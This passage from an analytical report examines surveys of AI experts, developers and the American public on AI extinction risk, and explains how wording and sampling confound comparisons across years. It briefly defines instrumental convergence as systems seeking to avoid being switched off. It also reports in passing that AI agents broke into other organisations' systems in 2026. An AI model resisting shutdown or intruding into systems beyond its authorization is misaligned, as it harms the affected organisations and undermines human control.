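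Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. The list also included around 100 doctoral students and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas. Many had never heard of the following two, or had heard only the name:

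- *Instrumental convergence* (63%) is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off.
- *Scalable oversight* (58%) means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them.

Field's abstract overstates this gap. It says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

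Experts who were familiar with AI safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also more likely to reject the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers.

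A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Safety researchers were 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine averages that Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7), which suggests that only seven of them answered. They know the vocabulary from their work, and a small group that is both very familiar with the ideas and very worried can create a correlation in the whole sample even if familiarity makes no difference among everyone else.

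Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. On this reading, engineers take the danger more seriously once they learn why a system might resist being switched off. But it could also be that people who already fear AI read about it and pick up the terms, while those who think the idea is silly never get that far. In that case, people who know the research would be more worried, but teaching it to sceptics wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

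In Field's data, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. This calls for caution about the first reading, because a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works.

Harvard undergraduates who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the CAIS statement. This also fits both readings, since students choose their classes.

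Experiments can separate the two explanations, because the researcher decides who learns what. Field gave each expert one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of what years of familiarity might do.

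The talk at Harvard moved newcomers' estimates much further, by 12 points on average, which supports the idea that exposure to the arguments can change minds. But before the talk, attendees who knew a great deal about the subject gave no higher estimates than those who knew little. This is what one would expect if worried people seek out the subject, because everyone there had already been interested enough to spend an evening on it.

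To test this with developers, researchers could offer a course on AI safety to a large group, admit a random half of those who sign up, and ask everyone in the group the same questions before and after. The first set of answers would show whether those who signed up were already more worried than those who didn't, and comparing the two halves afterward would show what the course changed.

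## Whether views shifted between 2018 and 2026

The American public has become more worried about AI since 2022, and AI researchers probably have too. It is much harder to say whether software developers have, because no two developer surveys used the same statement, answer options or sample.

### What makes up a difference between two years

Apart from chance, the difference between two surveys' results has three parts:

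observed difference = change in opinion + effect of the new wording + effect of the new sample

Agreement was 30 points lower in JetBrains' 2023 survey than in the Spiceworks survey a year earlier. But Spiceworks asked IT buyers about an "existential threat", while JetBrains asked developers about "hostile" AGI. Opinion may not have changed, if the new wording lowered agreement by 25 points and the new sample lowered it by 5. Concern could also have risen by 10 points, if the wording lowered agreement by 30 and the sample by 10. We can't separate these effects using the two surveys alone, so we can't tell whether views shifted.

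To isolate the change in opinion, a company has to repeat the statement, answer options and preceding questions, and recruit and weight respondents in the same way. JetBrains recruited through more platforms in 2025 than in 2023, so even an identical question about hostile AGI would have reached a somewhat different mix of developers.

A perfect repeat still wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind, because people enter and leave the profession. Suppose 20% of developers agreed in 2018 that AI threatens humanity, and newcomers had replaced 40% of them by 2026. If 40% of the newcomers agree and everyone else thinks what they thought before, agreement is now

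0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28%

Asking the same people again avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who answer surveys every month. In spring 2026, the survey repeated a question from summer 2025.

Nobody appears to have published results from asking developers or IT staff in two different years whether they agree with the same statement about existential risk. Devographics asked web developers about such a statement in 2025, but accounts of the survey's 2026 edition don't report a second result. The closest comparison is Stack Overflow's question about whether AI threatens jobs. The share of respondents who saw no threat fell slightly between 2024 and 2025.

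The surveys at either end of the period allow a rough comparison of mood. Among respondents who took a side, 21% were more worried than excited about AI in Stack Overflow's 2018 survey, and 44% had a negative opinion of it in State of Devs 2026. The difference probably means that developers like AI less than they used to, but people can have a negative opinion of AI without fearing extinction.

### One open question since 2022

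The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory runs the longest unchanged series on extinction. It asks 300 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, to list the three events they think could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It then counts how many name AI.

| Wave | Named AI among three causes | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
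| December 2022 | 7% | 21 |
| April 2023 | 12% | 36 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 45 |
| Latest, probably 2026 | 24% | 72 |

The 17-point rise from the first wave to the last would have a margin of error of about 6 points in random samples of this size. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it could easily explain the increase from 12% to 15%.

It is less clear whether fear of AI has risen. The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The first wave took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when someone afraid of thinking machines might still have written "technology". The same person would now probably write "AI" and be counted in the AI category without being any more afraid. Respondents can also give at most three answers, so if fewer list a pandemic now that Covid is further in the past, more have room to list AI.

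The Observatory treats the result as a measure of awareness. It calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. It has also asked people to estimate the probability of extinction, and found that the two measures usually showed similar trends, which makes a real rise more likely.

Mixing this series with another could easily make the trend appear to go the wrong way. For example, placing the 9% from Rethink Priorities' British survey of summer 2024 after the Observatory's 15% from April would show a sharp fall, even though the Observatory's own series rises.

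### Other repeated questions

Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI in everyday life, with 55% expecting it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Few of them seem to have noticed more AI around them in that time. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which ran both surveys, found that 21% said in both years that AI affected their daily lives a lot, while the share who saw no effect rose from 14% to 17%.

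By late September the share expecting more harm than good was almost unchanged at 53%. In the meantime, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. People may have taken those events seriously without connecting them to their own daily lives.

Two other repeated surveys also found that views of AI had become more negative, though on questions that weren't about extinction. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

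### The polls of autumn 2026

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how warnings about extinction spread from specialists to the general news in early September 2026. Several pollsters then asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects their results, along with an earlier one from January.

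| Poll in 2026 | People | What it asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 33% right pace, 6% too slowly, 1% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should US AI companies stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
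| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should they stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | 14% current pace, 5% faster, 4% don't know or no answer |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% | 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
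| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 21% right pace, 1% too slowly, 7% don't know |

The CBS and Quinnipiac results differ by 22 points, although the pollsters asked their questions about a week apart. Based on the published margins of error, chance would explain about 4 of those points. Opinion can hardly have moved by the rest in a week, so most of the gap must come from the questions and the samples. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to stop development and a point at which it could resume, and two and a half times as many chose to stop as in the CBS poll. If CBS had asked its question in 2023 and Quinnipiac had asked its own in 2026, the results would have looked like a large shift in opinion.

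Fox News and The Economist both polled registered voters, and their results suggest a 12-point rise between January and October. But Fox asked about the *use* of AI and included "about the right pace" in its question, while The Economist mentioned only the two extremes. Some of the rise may be real, but these polls can't show how much.

Comparing groups within each poll is safer, because everyone in a given poll answered the same question. In January, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too quickly. In the three autumn polls with published results by party, the gap was between 22 and 27 points, so the parties' views have probably diverged.

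The questions about catastrophe varied just as much. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by the London firm Public First on September 13–15, found that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune. About ten days later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

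CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but such harm could fall far short of ending humanity. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

In a poll run from May 29 to June 3, before the September warnings, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity would *likely* go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The rise from 27% to 63% doesn't necessarily mean that views changed, because the questions were worded differently. A person who puts the chance at 10% could deny in June that extinction was likely and call it a moderate risk in September.

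Jain's poll also gives a reason to doubt that people hold such views firmly. Only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their top two issues. About 2% ranked it there and thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't rank it there. Roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely therefore ranked AI in their top two, compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether people prioritized AI. Views held this loosely could change quickly with the news, in either direction.

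Support for government action is broader. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### AI researchers on slowing down

In November, Sandle wrote that unease was spreading beyond "a small group of safety campaigners", citing a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Showing that unease has spread requires an earlier figure for comparison.

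In University College London's 2024 survey, four in ten AI researchers said that AI should not be developed as fast as possible, and 29% said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025). The 2024 and 2026 questions differ, but anyone who wants to slow AI development must also reject developing it as fast as possible. If the researchers answered consistently, at most about 40% of them wanted a slowdown in 2024, and more than half did in 2026. The rise could be larger than 10 points, because many people who reject maximum speed are happy with the current pace.

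A real shift among AI researchers seems likely, because a stronger claim found more support in 2026 than a weaker one had in 2024. This is likely even though about 30% of the researchers in 2024 took neither side, and some of them might have chosen "slow down" if the survey had offered it. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of researchers. The shift is in views on policy and may not reflect more concern about existential risk, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or job losses.

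### The statement by 1,171 employees

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement listed with 1,171 signatures. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

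The signatures can't be treated as a poll of the people who build AI, because the statement has no defined pool of potential signers. The share who signed would be 23% if that pool were 5,000 people and 2% if it were 50,000. Its size depends on whether one counts all of Google's staff or only its AI researchers, and whether one includes lawyers and salespeople.

Unlike a survey, the statement also gave people no way to record disagreement, so an employee who read it and rejected it looks the same in the data as one who never saw it. The widely quoted total also had no fixed closing date. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), on the code-sharing site GitHub, listed 1,134 signatories on July 28, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories one day after publication.

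The list does show that more than a thousand people inside these companies were willing to endorse a warning about losing control of AI. The number who agree is probably higher, since 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, and others who shared the concern may not have wanted to sign at all. But employees whose chief executive had signed may have felt some pressure to join in.

Signing also commits people to rather little. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, wording that Fortune called careful and slightly vague. It doesn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories' comments show that this left room for different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must slow down to survive, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed partly to make the possible need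 for coordination widely known. Christian Ryan of Anthropic called a US-supported effort "existential" for liberty and prosperity, using the word in a different sense from Bostrom's.

Meta's leaders did not sign the CAIS statement in 2023, but its chief AI scientist and several senior colleagues signed this one. They may have signed because views at the company changed, or only because this text is milder. The signatures aren't evidence of what programmers in general think, since most don't work at a frontier AI company and couldn't have signed.

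### From the public and researchers to developers

Developers probably moved in the same direction, since they follow the same news and many of them work every day with the kind of agents that caused the incidents of 2026. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove worry, as 48% of daily AI users in the Rutgers survey were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. Many developers are also under 30, an age group that became much more pessimistic about jobs within a year.

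But the views of technical people and the public have moved in opposite directions before. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the mean probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans naming AI as a possible cause of extinction rose.

Some of what changed among the public also can't have changed much among developers. Many Americans may have heard only recently that AI might end humanity, but most developers knew of the idea and had formed a view by 2023. The widening gap between Democrats and Republicans is an American development, so it would have less effect on surveys such as JetBrains', which draw on developers worldwide.

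The researchers are the better guide to developers' views, because their training and daily work are more like developers' own. Their shift and the cooler mood in State of Devs make it more likely than not that developers worry more about AI now than they did in 2023. These results don't show how much more they worry, or whether extinction is part of the worry. The Observatory's 17-point rise can't be added to JetBrains' 19%, because the two questions measure different things.
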